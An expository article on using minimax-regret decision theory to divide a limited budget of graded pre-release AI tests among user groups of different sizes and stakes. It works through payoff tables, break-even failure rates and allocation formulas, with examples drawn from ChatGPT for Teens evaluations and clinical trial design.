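# Minimax-regret allocation of pre-release AI testing across groups of users

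## Which user groups to test most before release

Minimax-regret allocation is a way of dividing a limited number of observations among groups of people when the results will guide a decision about each group. Economists and statisticians developed it for randomized clinical trials. AI developers face a similar problem before a release because they can run and grade only so many conversations and must choose which users those conversations will represent.

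Suppose a developer can pay for 2,000 tests, each a graded interaction with the system. Office workers who want help with documents make up 60% of the expected users, and people in acute distress make up 1%. If tests are allocated in proportion to users, the office workers get 1,200 and the people in distress get 20. A system that mishandles one in ten conversations with people in distress would then pass all 20 tests about 12% of the time. Moving 180 tests from the large group to the small one would cut the standard error of the small group's estimated failure rate by about two thirds and raise the large group's by only about 8%. That looks worthwhile on precision alone, but the office workers are sixty times as numerous, so a slightly worse decision about them could do more total harm than a much better decision about the small group prevents. The stakes are higher for the small group,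 because a bad answer to someone considering suicide may lead to a death, while a bad answer about a spreadsheet wastes an afternoon. The developer also probably knows much less about people in distress than about office workers, whose needs are familiar from earlier versions of the system.

Cost limits the number of tests. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) separates the cost of querying a system from the cost of grading its answers. For querying, it cites $9,337 in API credits to run a single language model through HELM, a large benchmark suite. A program can grade a task that has a known answer, but open-ended conversations often need a human grader, and sometimes an expert.

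### Reporting results by group

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how an average can hide poor performance for one group. An evaluation set holds 100 data points, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that is right about every point from A and wrong about every point from B scores 90% overall.

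The system's reported score depends on the averaging rule. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between micro-averaging, which favours whatever is frequent in the data; macro-averaging, which weights each group equally; and reporting only the worst group's score. In the example, these give 90%, 50% and 0% respectively. None is right for every purpose, and the paper recommends reporting the uncertainty of small-group results alongside the scores.

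Errors for different groups can also cancel out in overall figures. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) examined how well language models predict what users will decide in conversations with software agents. Positive biases for some personas nearly offset negative biases for others, so the overall figures looked reassuring. A different mix of cases could have changed those figures even if performance within each group had stayed the same.

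Many of the best-known disaggregated evaluations came from outsiders who studied systems already on the market. Barocas and colleagues point out that development teams can do the same work before deployment to decide whether a system is ready. They note a parallel in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration requires trial results to be reported separately by race, gender and age. But the number of groups grows quickly. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) calls it infeasible to cover every intersection of subgroups, and Kawano and colleagues observe that spreading a budget over many groups leaves imprecise estimates for groups with few graded results.

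A developer who reports results by group still has to decide how precise each group's result needs to be. That depends on what the developer will do with the result. Tests that could not change any decision are a waste, even if they make an estimate more precise.

### Maximin, minimax regret and the Bayesian alternative

Decision theory offers a way to choose which user groups to test most. Charles Manski, an econometrician at Northwestern University, has spent some twenty-five years studying how to use data to choose treatments. His *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) restates the theory's basic terms for medicine. A decision maker has a set of possible actions and a list of states of nature, which are the ways the world might be, given what the decision maker knows. Each action produces some amount of welfare in each state. The decision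 maker wants as much welfare as possible but does not know which state is true.

This example uses illustrative payoffs for one group of users and two possible states. In the good state, the system helps the group on balance, and releasing it yields +3. In the bad state, it does more harm than good, and releasing it yields −1. Withholding the system yields 0 in either state.

| Action | Good state | Bad state | Worst welfare | Largest regret |
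|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +3 (regret 0) | −1 (regret 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Withhold | 0 (regret 3) | 0 (regret 0) | 0 | 3 |

A developer who follows the maximin criterion chooses the action with the highest minimum welfare. Releasing can produce −1 and withholding never produces less than 0, so this developer withholds. Regret is the welfare that an action loses compared with the best action in the same state. A developer who follows the minimax-regret criterion chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret. Releasing a bad system loses 1 and withholding a good one loses 3, so this developer releases. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that the two criteria lead to the same choice when the best achievable welfare is the same in every state. Here it is 3 in one state and 0 in the other, and the maximin comparison does not use the 3.

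If the developer can release to a random fraction *a* of the group, the maximum regret falls further. Regret is 3(1 − *a*) in the good state and *a* in the bad one. The maximum is lowest where the two are equal, at *a* = 3/4, and it is also 3/4 there. In general, when the effect lies between a negative lower bound and a positive upper bound, the fraction that minimizes maximum regret is upper/(upper − lower). *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) attributes this formula to earlier work by Manski.

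The choice to release depends on the payoffs. If the harm were 5 instead of 1, minimax regret would also lead to withholding. The criterion treats a forgone benefit as equal to a harm of the same size, so a developer who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to help has to give harms larger values in the payoffs.

Suppose the developer now runs a batch of tests that gives the right overall verdict nine times out of ten in either state, and follows that verdict. Expected welfare is 2.7 in the good state and −0.1 in the bad state. A maximin developer compares −0.1 with the 0 from withholding, and so ignores the tests and withholds. In the bad state, any procedure that sometimes releases has negative expected welfare, so even flawless tests could only match the 0 that never releasing guarantees. Under maximin, therefore, no division of tests among groups can beat running no tests, and there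 is no reason to test one group more than another. Under minimax regret, the same imperfect batch is worth running. The expected loss is 0.3 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad state, so the maximum regret drops from 1 to 0.3.

The statistician Leonard Savage noticed this feature of maximin in 1951 and called the criterion "ultrapessimistic". Manski proved the result in 2004 for the case where the mean outcome of the status quo is known. Montiel Olea and colleagues extended it, showing that under their assumptions, keeping the status quo regardless of the data is maximin-optimal if the status quo has its worst outcome in a state where it is the right choice. That condition could fail for some users, because going without the system might harm them most in exactly the states where the system would help. This argument for ignoring the tests would then not apply. The result also assumes that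 procedures are judged by their average performance over repeated samples. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) finds that when they are judged by a quantile of performance instead, a procedure that uses the data can solve the maximin problem, as long as its error probabilities are not too large.

A Bayesian developer would instead put a prior probability *q* on the good state and maximize expected welfare. Release has expected welfare 3*q* − (1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 1, which is positive when *q* is above 1/4. The batch of tests described above adds 0.6 to expected welfare when *q* is 0.25 and 0.18 when *q* is 0.1. It adds nothing when *q* is 0.9, because a developer that confident would release even after a failing verdict.

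Manski considers the Bayesian approach well motivated when the prior has a credible foundation, but statisticians have long disagreed about where such priors should come from. He quotes the Bayesian statistician James Berger's warning that the analysis may be "terrible in a practical sense if an inappropriate prior distribution is used". In AI testing, this problem is likely to be worst for unfamiliar groups. Two developers with priors of 0.25 and 0.9 would run very different numbers of tests on the same group, and before testing neither would have much evidence that the other's prior was wrong. Minimax regret requires no probabilities, but it does require a list of possible states, and adding or removing states can change the answer.

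A different objection, which Herman Chernoff raised in 1954, is that adding an option nobody takes can reverse a minimax-regret choice. If the developer in the table gains a third option that yields −10 in the good state and +5 in the bad one, the best achievable welfare in the bad state becomes 5. The largest regrets are then 6 for release, 5 for withholding and 13 for the new option, so the developer switches from releasing to withholding. Chernoff thought this a very serious defect. Manski replied, and *Econometrics For Decision Making* repeats, that the effect on welfare is what matters, and that no other option does at least as well as a unique minimax-regret choice in every state and better in at least one. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but the developer still has to settle the list of options, including any restricted form of release, before computing regret.

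### From sampling inspection to trial enrolment

Since the release decision will depend on test results, the developer needs to evaluate a whole procedure in advance. Such a procedure is called a statistical treatment rule, which is a function that assigns a treatment, or a split between treatments, to every possible set of data. An example is "Release to this group if its tests show more benefit than harm on average." Manski calls a rule that chooses whichever option did better in the sample an empirical success rule, and reports that it comes close to minimax regret in common trial settings. When there are two options, a rule's expected regret in a given state is the probability of a wrong choice multiplied by the welfare lost through that choice. Conventional hypothesis tests instead hold the chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment at 5%, usually allow a 10 to 20% chance of wrongly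 rejecting a good one, and do not account for the size of the loss.

The framework goes back to Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), which treats the design of an experiment as part of the decision problem. In one example, close to a release decision, a buyer must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods from a limited random sample, because inspecting every unit would cost too much. The buyer prefers to accept the lot if its defect rate is below some threshold and to reject it if the rate is above, and the loss from a mistake grows with the distance between the true rate and the threshold. Another example resembles the allocation problem. Observations cost the same from either of two sources, whose standard deviations are 1 and 3. Wald thought it "intuitively clear" that the experimenter should take more observations from the noisier source, but he gave no ratio.

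Wald focused mainly on maximin and Bayesian decisions. Savage proposed minimax regret in his 1951 review of Wald's book. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, applied it to treatment choice with data from a randomized experiment. Letting treatment depend on characteristics such as age fits it more closely to the patient but leaves fewer observations to support each choice. Manski derived bounds on the maximum regret of finer and coarser rules, and from them a sample size beyond which the finer rule is certain to be preferable. In the working paper of the same title, Manski (2003) concluded that prevailing practice was too conservative in using such characteristics. He also mentioned that the same concepts could be used to choose a sample design.

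Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, applied that suggestion to the size of a trial. They look for a sample large enough that some treatment rule has a maximum regret of at most a chosen value ε. The resulting trials can be much smaller than conventional ones. In a melanoma trial that compared lymph node removal with observation, the investigators had accepted a 17% chance of missing a 5-percentage-point difference in survival, which amounts to a regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. Using that value as ε, and counting the side effect lymphedema as a one-fifth loss of welfare, Manski and Tetenov later calculated that 488 patients would have been enough, compared with the 1,939 the trial enrolled.

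In *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked how to divide a fixed number of trial places among groups that may respond differently. They knew of no earlier work on this question in this literature. Their main result is an explicit formula that gives small groups a larger share of places than their share of the population. Researchers have derived minimax-regret rules analytically in very few cases, according to *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025).

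Dominitz and Manski (2025) apply the same decision theory to a different question about AI. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, they ask whether advanced AI will outperform people at making decisions when important data are missing, and they see no sign that current machine learning is on course to do so. The decision maker in their paper is the AI system, whereas in pre-release testing it is the developer testing the system.

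No published work appears to have applied the enrolment result to AI testing, so the application here is an extension of it. Hu and colleagues mention a company that divides an experimental budget among customer subgroups, and remark that similar considerations bear on collecting data to train AI systems, but their theorems are about randomized trials. In these trials, half the participants in each group receive the treatment, and comparing them with the other half shows its effect. A graded conversation has no untreated counterpart, so the developer has to assign a value to what a good or bad answer does for a user relative to having no system at all.

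## Setting out the release decision and its payoffs

Before running any tests, a developer needs a list of possible actions and a value for each outcome. The developer can release the system to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or release, restrict or withhold it group by group. Five groups with three options each give 243 combinations. But if total welfare is the sum of the effects on all users, the best choice for one group does not depend on the choice for another, so the developer can make five separate decisions.

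In a joint decision, the system goes to everyone or to no one. Suppose release brings 99% of users an average gain of 0.2 and the other 1% an average loss of 10. The average effect is 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.098, so a developer who knew these effects would release the system despite the small group's loss. Deciding separately for each group would let the developer withhold the system from the small group and raise the average to 0.198. A joint decision depends only on the population average, while separate decisions depend on the sign of each group's own net effect, so tests should be allocated differently in the two cases. A developer who publishes a model's weights can make only a joint decision, because anyone can then run the model.

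### Recognizing a group at the time of use

A developer can make separate decisions for different groups only if its system can recognize a group's members when they use it. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI began rolling out a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the signals the model uses, including how long the account has existed, the hours when its owner is active and the age the user gave. Accounts flagged as under 18 get a restricted version that reduces exposure to content such as graphic violence, romantic role play and depictions of self-harm. In August the company relaunched this version as a product. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the product automatically includes anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the model estimates to be under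 18.

The January announcement gives no error rate. The best-known figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report about a plan to allow explicit conversations for adults only. According to NDTV's account of that report, the system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases at one stage of testing, which The Decoder said would amount to millions of minors. The rate may have changed. In September 2026, testers for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually said outright that they were 13. None of the accounts moved to the teen version, and a week is a long time for a child to spend in the wrong version. However, a handful of accounts cannot establish an error rate, and new accounts gave the model little history to work with.

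The model also misclassifies adults as teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version, but again gives no error rate. An adult can correct the error by verifying their age, whereas a teenager misclassified as an adult has little reason to do so.

These errors make separate decisions less valuable. Suppose a feature brings each adult a gain of 1 and each minor a loss of 5, and 100 of every 1,000 users are minors. Releasing the feature to everyone yields 900 − 500 = 400, while releasing it only to adults, with perfect age detection, would yield 900. If the system mistakes 12% of the minors for adults and an assumed 5% of the adults for minors, then 12 minors get the feature and 45 adults lose it. The total is 855 − 60 = 795, still far more than the 400 from releasing to everyone. But about a third of the accounts labelled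 as minors now belong to adults. The developer is deciding for everyone with that label, so tests that imitated only minors would misjudge the group.

For groups defined by use, such as people in acute distress, the system has to recognize members from the conversation. Common Sense Media asked psychiatrists to mark which of 390 mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. After the August launch, ChatGPT offered a resource in 74% of the 201 cases they marked. It also offered a resource in 27 of 30 replies about ADHD, where the psychiatrists thought none was needed. These figures measure recognition only roughly, because a system can recognize distress without offering a resource.

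A restricted version also needs its own tests, because its payoff can be higher or lower than those of both release and withholding. Common Sense Media ran the same prompts on teen accounts before and after the launch. The share of replies that encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, but the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the new restrictions may not be the cause. OpenAI chose to restrict ChatGPT for minors, while Common Sense Media wants the company to keep minors off ChatGPT until it can offer them a safe version.

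### The break-even failure rate

A simple model is enough to put numbers on the payoffs. Let a good conversation be worth *B* to the user, and let a failure cost *L* compared with a good conversation, so that a failed one yields *B* − *L*. If a share *p* of conversations fail, the net effect of release per conversation is

*B* − *pL*.

This is zero at the break-even failure rate, *p\** = *B*/*L*. A single test has two possible outcomes, which lie *L* apart, so its standard deviation is *L*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). At break-even the noise is therefore

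*s* = *L*√(*p\**(1 − *p\**)) = √(*B*(*L* − *B*)).

With *B* = 1 and *L* = 50, the break-even failure rate is 2% and the noise is 50 × 0.14 = 7. The table shows how both change with *L*, the loss from a failure, when *B* stays at 1.

| Cost of a failure (*L*) | Break-even failure rate (*p\**) | Noise of one test (*s*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 20% | 2 |
| 10 | 10% | 3 |
| 50 | 2% | 7 |

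The noise depends on the true failure rate, which the developer does not yet know. It is sensible to calculate the noise at the break-even failure rate, because a system that fails much more or much less often than that is easy to judge with a reasonable number of tests. This approximation gets worse when the break-even rate is very low.

Failures also differ in severity. If half of them cause a loss of 10 and half a loss of 90, the average loss is still 50 and the break-even rate is still 2%, but the noise rises from 7 to 9. A developer who treats all failures as equally severe will underestimate the noise in groups where a few failures cause most of the loss.

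The units also have to match across groups. If members of one group have ten times as many conversations as members of another, release affects each member of the first group ten times as much for the same *B*, *L* and *p*. The developer should then multiply the first group's net effect and noise by ten before comparing the groups.

The model can be used to judge the 20 tests that proportional allocation gave to people in acute distress. If *B* = 1 and *L* = 50, release breaks even at a failure rate of 2%. One failure in 20 tests is a rate of 5%, so a developer who follows the sample average releases only if all 20 tests are clean. If the true failure rate is 4%, release loses 1 per conversation and all 20 tests come out clean 44% of the time, so the expected regret is 0.44. Expected regret is highest, at 0.59, when the true failure rate is about 6.7%. A developer who withheld the system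 without testing it would risk a regret of 1, the full benefit of a flawless system.

Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, interprets regret as what a policymaker would owe if they had to compensate people for every wrong decision. The maximum regret is then the largest compensation bill. In the example, 20 tests reduce that bill from 1 to 0.59 per conversation.

*B* and *L* can be hard to choose, but the break-even rate depends only on their ratio. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) describes forced-choice questions that can reveal such ratios. In cancer screening, one might ask a clinician how many extra cancers found would justify one missed because of AI. For a chatbot, the question is how many good conversations would make up for one failure, and an answer of 49 gives *L* = 50. The paper advises against asking experts for the probabilities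 as well, because experts tend to overestimate their own accuracy. This suits pre-release testing because the failure rate comes from tests, so people need to supply only the values.

### Compared with what?

The value of withholding depends on what users would do instead. If the alternative is no AI, *B* is the full benefit of having the system. If the alternative is the previous model, the benefit that both models provide cancels out. If the old model fails at rate *p*₀ and is otherwise just as useful, the net effect of the new one is (*p*₀ − *p*)*L*, and the break-even failure rate is *p*₀.

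The choice of baseline can reverse the decision. Suppose a new model has a failure rate of 1.5% and the old one has a rate of 1%, with *B* = 1 and *L* = 50 as before. The new model's net effect per conversation is 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 compared with no AI, but −0.25 compared with the old model. If the new model were also more useful, by 0.5 per good conversation, the break-even failure rate would rise from 1% to 2% and the developer should release it. The old model's failure rate is also an estimate, though years of use may have made it precise.

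The right baseline is what would actually happen if the model were withheld, which may differ by group. Office workers who cannot have the new model will probably keep using the old one. Teenagers whom a company bars from its chatbot may go without, use a competitor's, or register as adults and get a version with fewer safeguards. In the last case, withholding may be worse for them than a restricted release, and its payoff is not zero.

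### Whose welfare counts

A developer's own gains and losses can favor a different decision from those of its users. Lehner and Yeo give an illustrative case in which AI helps clinicians detect cancer. They score diagnoses with AI at 0.40 per patient and diagnoses without it at 0.18. They then add the consequences for the clinic when someone traces a good or bad decision to the AI. They assume that reviews would uncover 80% of the cancers missed because of AI but only 1% of those found because of it, and that each discovered miss harms the clinic greatly. The clinic's expected utility from using AI then falls to 0.15, below the 0.18 from not using it, even though patients do better with AI.

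Lehner and Yeo's real-world example is Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. A study in September 2023 found that Cruise taxis caused 94% fewer accidents than comparable human-driven taxis. About a week after the study was released, a human driver hit a pedestrian and pushed the person into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged the person about 20 feet. California pulled the company's licence, and General Motors ended its investment about a year later. Lehner and Yeo argue that overall safety rates did not seem to matter much in the decision to take the taxis off the road.

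The error can also go the other way, when a developer collects revenue from every conversation but pays for only part of the harm. Suppose it earns 0.2 per conversation and bears 5% of a failure cost of 50. Its private break-even failure rate is 0.2/2.5 = 8%, four times the public's 2%. At any failure rate between the two, release would profit the developer but harm users overall. Lawsuits narrow the gap by making the developer pay for more of the harm. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, counts at least a dozen against OpenAI that allege delusions, self-harm or suicide. But lawsuits and bad publicity follow visible failures, so a developer that considered only its own costs would test most where failures are likely to be publicized, even though failures elsewhere may do more harm.

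Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) assigns the choice of a welfare function to society and the list of possible states to researchers. AI developers usually make both choices themselves. Publishing the values of *B* and *L* for each group would at least let outsiders see the assumptions and recompute the break-even rates. These values should include harm to people other than the user, such as fraud victims.

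### Weighting wrongful release more heavily

A developer can put extra weight on the regret from a harmful release instead of giving harms larger values in the payoffs. The economist Aleksey Tetenov developed this approach in 2012. His asymmetric regret multiplies the loss from wrongly adopting a new treatment by a factor *K* and leaves the loss from wrongly rejecting one unchanged. If a release could gain 3 or lose 1, and the developer runs no tests, the weighted maximum regret is *K* for releasing and 3 for withholding, so the developer withholds when *K* is above 3.

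*K* determines how strong the test evidence for release has to be. If the estimated net effect is roughly normal, the best rule under this criterion is to release when the estimate is more than a certain number of standard errors above zero. That number is 0 for *K* = 1, about 0.85 for *K* = 10 and about 1.64 for *K* = 102, the last being the threshold of a conventional one-sided test at the 5% level. A developer who follows that convention acts as if a wrongful release were about a hundred times as bad as a wrongful refusal of the same size.

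Suppose a group gets 400 tests, again with *B* = 1 and *L* = 50. The standard error near break-even is 7/√400 = 0.35. With *K* = 1, the developer releases if fewer than 8 tests fail, a failure rate below 2%. With *K* = 10 the limit is about 5 failures, and with *K* = 102 it is about 3.

With *K* raised to 10, the developer would still accept an observed failure rate of up to 1.94% after 40,000 tests, close to the break-even rate of 2%, because with that much evidence a wrongful release is unlikely except when the harm is small. Multiplying *L* by 10 instead would lower the break-even rate itself to 0.2%, and no amount of testing would raise it. A larger *L* is appropriate if a failure does more harm than the developer first thought, and a larger *K* if the developer's estimate of the harm is unchanged but they think causing a harm is worse than failing to provide an equal benefit. Raising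 both for the same reason would count that reason twice.

### Releasing to a fraction of users

If the failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 8%, the net effect with *B* = 1 and *L* = 50 ranges from +1 to −3. Without tests, releasing to everyone has a maximum regret of 3, and withholding from everyone has a maximum regret of 1. The formula given earlier for releasing to a fraction of users, which Manski calls diversification, gives a release to a quarter of users. Regret is then 0.75 in both the best state and the worst. Manski compares this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket, since a fractional release makes both kinds of error but limits the size of each.

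The 20 tests described above do better, with a maximum regret of 0.59. Combining the two approaches reduces this to 0.37 if the developer releases to 63% of the group after 20 clean tests and to no one otherwise. Limiting the release is still worthwhile after a perfect result because 20 clean tests are weak evidence that the failure rate is below 2%.

A short staged rollout provides little diversification because it limits access only temporarily. OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, and expected to finish within two weeks (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). If access grows steadily from zero to all users over two weeks, users miss the equivalent of one week of full access. Over a year, that is the same as releasing to about 98% of users. With a net effect of −3, the regret would be 2.94, nearly as much as from an immediate release to everyone.

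A staged rollout gives the developer a chance to stop. If the developer discovered the harm by the end of the second week and withdrew the system, the loss averaged over the year would be only 3/52, or about 0.06, far below the 0.75 from a permanent release to a quarter of users. So the same rollout can be much worse or much better than diversification, depending on whether the developer would notice the problem in time and act on it. Diversification is designed for a one-time choice and limits the loss even if the developer learns nothing afterwards.

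The rollout of ChatGPT for Teens also differs from Manski and Tetenov's model, in which the planner cannot tell members of the population apart and assigns them to treatments at random, so it does not matter who gets which treatment. The rollout varied by country. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) gave September 8 as the expected date for full availability in Australia. Users in the first countries may differ from users in later ones, so early results may not apply to everyone. Teenagers still waiting also had an earlier version of ChatGPT, so the comparison was between two versions, not between a system and nothing.

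The model also assumes that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. This is plausible for bad health advice that harms only the person who asked for it. It fails for a system that helps people commit fraud, because criminals have more reason than others to seek access. If most of them ended up among the quarter of users with access, withholding the system from the other three quarters would remove most of the benefit but little of the harm.

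## Calculating how many tests each group gets

After setting the payoffs, the developer calculates the most regret each group could suffer if it gets *n* tests. The developer then divides the available tests among the groups so that the total of these regrets is as small as possible.

### One group's maximum regret

Suppose the developer releases the system to a group whenever the group's tests show a positive net effect on average. With *n_g* tests of noise *s_g*, that average has a standard error of *s_g*/√*n_g*. If release would truly help, the developer makes a mistake when the average happens to fall below zero. For averages that are roughly normal, the probability of this is Φ(−*h*), where *h* is the true effect measured in standard errors and Φ(−*h*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −*h*. The mistake costs |τ_g|, so the expected regret is

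|τ_g| × Φ(−*h*) = (*s_g*/√*n_g*) × *h*Φ(−*h*).

A harmful release gives the same expression. The developer does not know *h*, but the last factor cannot get very large.

| True effect in standard errors (*h*) | Chance of a wrong decision | *h*Φ(−*h*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 23% | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 7% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.004 |

Mistakes are common when the effect is small, but then they cost little. When the effect is large they would cost a lot, but the tests almost always prevent them. The worst case lies in between, at about 0.75 standard errors, so the group's maximum regret is

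0.17 × *s_g*/√*n_g*.

Hu and colleagues prove this for randomized trials with normally distributed outcomes, and show that no other way of using the same data has a lower maximum regret. The standard error is larger in a trial because it compares two halves of a sample. If outcomes are equally noisy in both halves, a trial needs four participants for every test a developer would need to estimate an effect with the same precision. The larger standard error increases the regret but does not change how the observations should be divided among groups.

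The formula requires the noise level but no limit on how good or bad the system might be. Hu and colleagues point out that an upper bound on the noise will do if the exact level is unknown, because more noise always raises the maximum regret.

In the earlier example of a group with 400 tests and a standard error of 0.35, the maximum regret is 0.06 per conversation, at true failure rates of about 1.5% and 2.5%. The formula is unreliable for very small samples. For 20 tests it gives 0.27, less than half the exact value of 0.59 calculated earlier. This is because 20 tests of a system that fails 2% of the time usually contain no failures, so their average is far from normally distributed.

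For pass/fail outcomes, the exact minimax-regret rule can favor the option with the lower success rate in the sample. The economist Jörg Stoye derived the exact rule in 2009 for a trial that assigns each participant to one of two arms by coin flip. As Opocher presents it, the rule is to subtract 50% from each arm's success rate, multiply the result by the number of participants in that arm, and choose the arm with the larger product. If 24 of 40 treated participants and 35 of 60 untreated ones succeed, the products are 4 and 5, so the rule withholds the treatment even though the treated participants did better (60% against 58%). If 12 of 40 treated participants and 21 of 60 untreated ones succeed, the products are −8 and −9, so the rule provides the treatment even though the treated participants did worse (30% against 35%).

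Such cases also occur in real data. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) finds 18 subgroups in which a minimax-regret rule withholds a treatment that a conventional hypothesis test would provide. Many of these subgroups have arms of unequal size. The paper also finds cases where the rule provides a treatment with a negative estimated effect, which it describes as hard to justify once the data are in. A developer who compares test results with a fixed break-even rate has only one arm, and the exact rule is then a cutoff on the number of successes. The problem could return if the developer ran unequal numbers of tests on a new model and an old one.

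### Dividing the tests between separate decisions

When the developer decides separately for each group, total maximum regret is the sum of the groups' maximum regrets, each weighted by the group's share of users:

0.17 × Σ α_g *s_g*/√*n_g*.

Adding the maxima assumes that all groups could be in their worst cases at the same time. They all could be, as long as the developer assumes nothing about how one group's net effect relates to another's.

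At the best division, moving a test from one group to another cannot lower the total, so one more test must be worth the same in every group. An extra test in group *g* lowers the total by about 0.085 × α_g *s_g*/*n_g*^(3/2). Setting this equal across groups makes *n_g*^(3/2) proportional to α_g *s_g*, which gives the minimax-regret allocation:

*n_g* = *N* × (α_g *s_g*)^(2/3) / Σ (α_k *s_k*)^(2/3), where the sum runs over all groups *k*.

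If the noise is the same, a group with eight times as many users as another therefore gets four times as many tests. Larger groups get more tests in total, but fewer per user.

Manski and Tetenov had already derived the two-thirds power for group sizes in 2015, though Hu and colleagues knew of no earlier work on this question. They credit Karl Schlag with a similar result for two groups in 2006. Manski and Tetenov minimized an upper bound on maximum regret for outcomes in a known range. Hu and colleagues minimized maximum regret itself, for normally distributed outcomes, and let the noise differ between groups. Their solution is exact except for rounding to whole participants.

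In the earlier example, office workers make up 60% of users and people in acute distress make up 1%. Suppose *B* = 1 for both groups, *L* = 2 for the office workers and *L* = 50 for the people in distress, so that the noise is 1 and 7 respectively. Under the formula, the smaller group should get (0.01 × 7 / 0.6)^(2/3) = 0.24 times as many tests as the larger one. Proportional allocation gave the two groups 1,200 and 20 tests, whereas the formula gives them 985 and 235. This moves 215 tests to the people in distress, slightly more than the 180 suggested at the start.

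### An example with four groups

In a larger invented example, a developer has 10,000 tests to divide among four groups that make up 80%, 14%, 5% and 1% of users, and the noise is 1 in each group.

| | Minimax regret | Proportional | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for the 80% group | 6,561 | 8,000 | 2,500 |
| Tests for the 14% group | 2,053 | 1,400 | 2,500 |
| Tests for the 5% group | 1,033 | 500 | 2,500 |
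| Tests for the 1% group | 353 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Total maximum regret | 0.00256 | 0.00271 | 0.00340 |

Under proportional allocation, one more test in the smallest group would lower the total about nine times as much as one more in the largest. Under equal allocation, one more test in the largest group would lower it 80 times as much as one more in the smallest. The minimax-regret allocation divides the tests so that one more would lower the total equally in either group.

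The minimax-regret allocation reduces total regret by only 5% compared with proportional allocation. To match it, a developer would need about 11,200 tests under proportional allocation or about 17,600 under equal allocation. The difference is much larger for the smallest group, whose maximum regret per member falls from 0.017 under proportional allocation to 0.009 under the minimax-regret allocation. In the largest group, it rises from 0.0019 to 0.0021. A developer interested only in total regret could therefore keep proportional allocation with only a small increase in regret, but most of that increase would fall on the smaller groups.

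### How severity affects the number of tests

A group whose failures are ten times as harmful gets only about 2.2 times as many tests, before rescaling to the fixed total. If *B* stays at 1 and *L* rises from 10 to 100, the break-even failure rate falls from 10% to 1%. Each failure does more harm, but failures near break-even are also rarer, so the noise rises only from 3 to 9.95. Raising the ratio of these two noise values to the power 2/3 gives 2.2.

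In the four-group example, setting *B* = 1 and *L* = 10 in every group raises the noise from 1 to 3. The allocation does not change because the noise is still the same in every group. If *L* then rises to 100 in the smallest group alone, that group's tests increase from 353 to 753 and the largest group's fall from 6,561 to 6,289.

Multiplying both *B* and *L* by ten, as for a group whose members use the system ten times as often, raises the noise tenfold, so the group gets 4.6 times as many tests before rescaling.

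A developer may instead give wrongful release extra weight through Tetenov's factor *K*. Hu and colleagues do not consider this case, but the same method covers it. A group's weighted maximum regret is still a constant times *s_g*/√*n_g*, but the constant depends on *K*. It is about 0.17 for *K* = 1 and 0.44 for *K* = 10. If *K* is the same for every group, the constant cancels and the division of tests does not change. However, with *K* = 10 the developer needs nearly seven times as many tests to bring the weighted regret down to the same level. If *K* is 10 for one group and 1 for the others, that group gets about 1.9 times as many tests before rescaling, slightly less than it would get from a tenfold increase in *L*.

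### One decision for everyone

Hu and colleagues prove that proportional allocation is the minimax-regret choice for a joint decision, which depends only on the average net effect across all users. Their theorem assumes that the decision maker takes a simple average of all the results. A group's weight in that average is its share of the sample, which equals its share of the population only under proportional allocation.

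Unless tests are allocated in proportion to group size, a simple average of the results can be badly wrong. Suppose the developer in the four-group example uses the minimax-regret allocation, and each member of the largest group would gain 1 from release while everyone else would lose 3. The true average effect is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2. But the largest group makes up only 66% of the tests, so the simple average is about −0.38 and the developer withholds a beneficial system from everyone. More tests would not help, and if all the effects were ten times as large, the loss would be too. Since Hu and colleagues put no limit on the effects, using a simple average makes the maximum regret infinite for every allocation except the proportional one.

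The developer can avoid this problem by averaging the results within each group and weighting each average by the group's share of users, as survey statisticians routinely do. This estimate of the population average is correct on average under any allocation that gives every group some tests, and its standard error is √(Σ α_g² *s_g*²/*n_g*). Maximum regret is 0.17 times this standard error, by the same reasoning as for a single group, so the best allocation is the one that minimizes the standard error.

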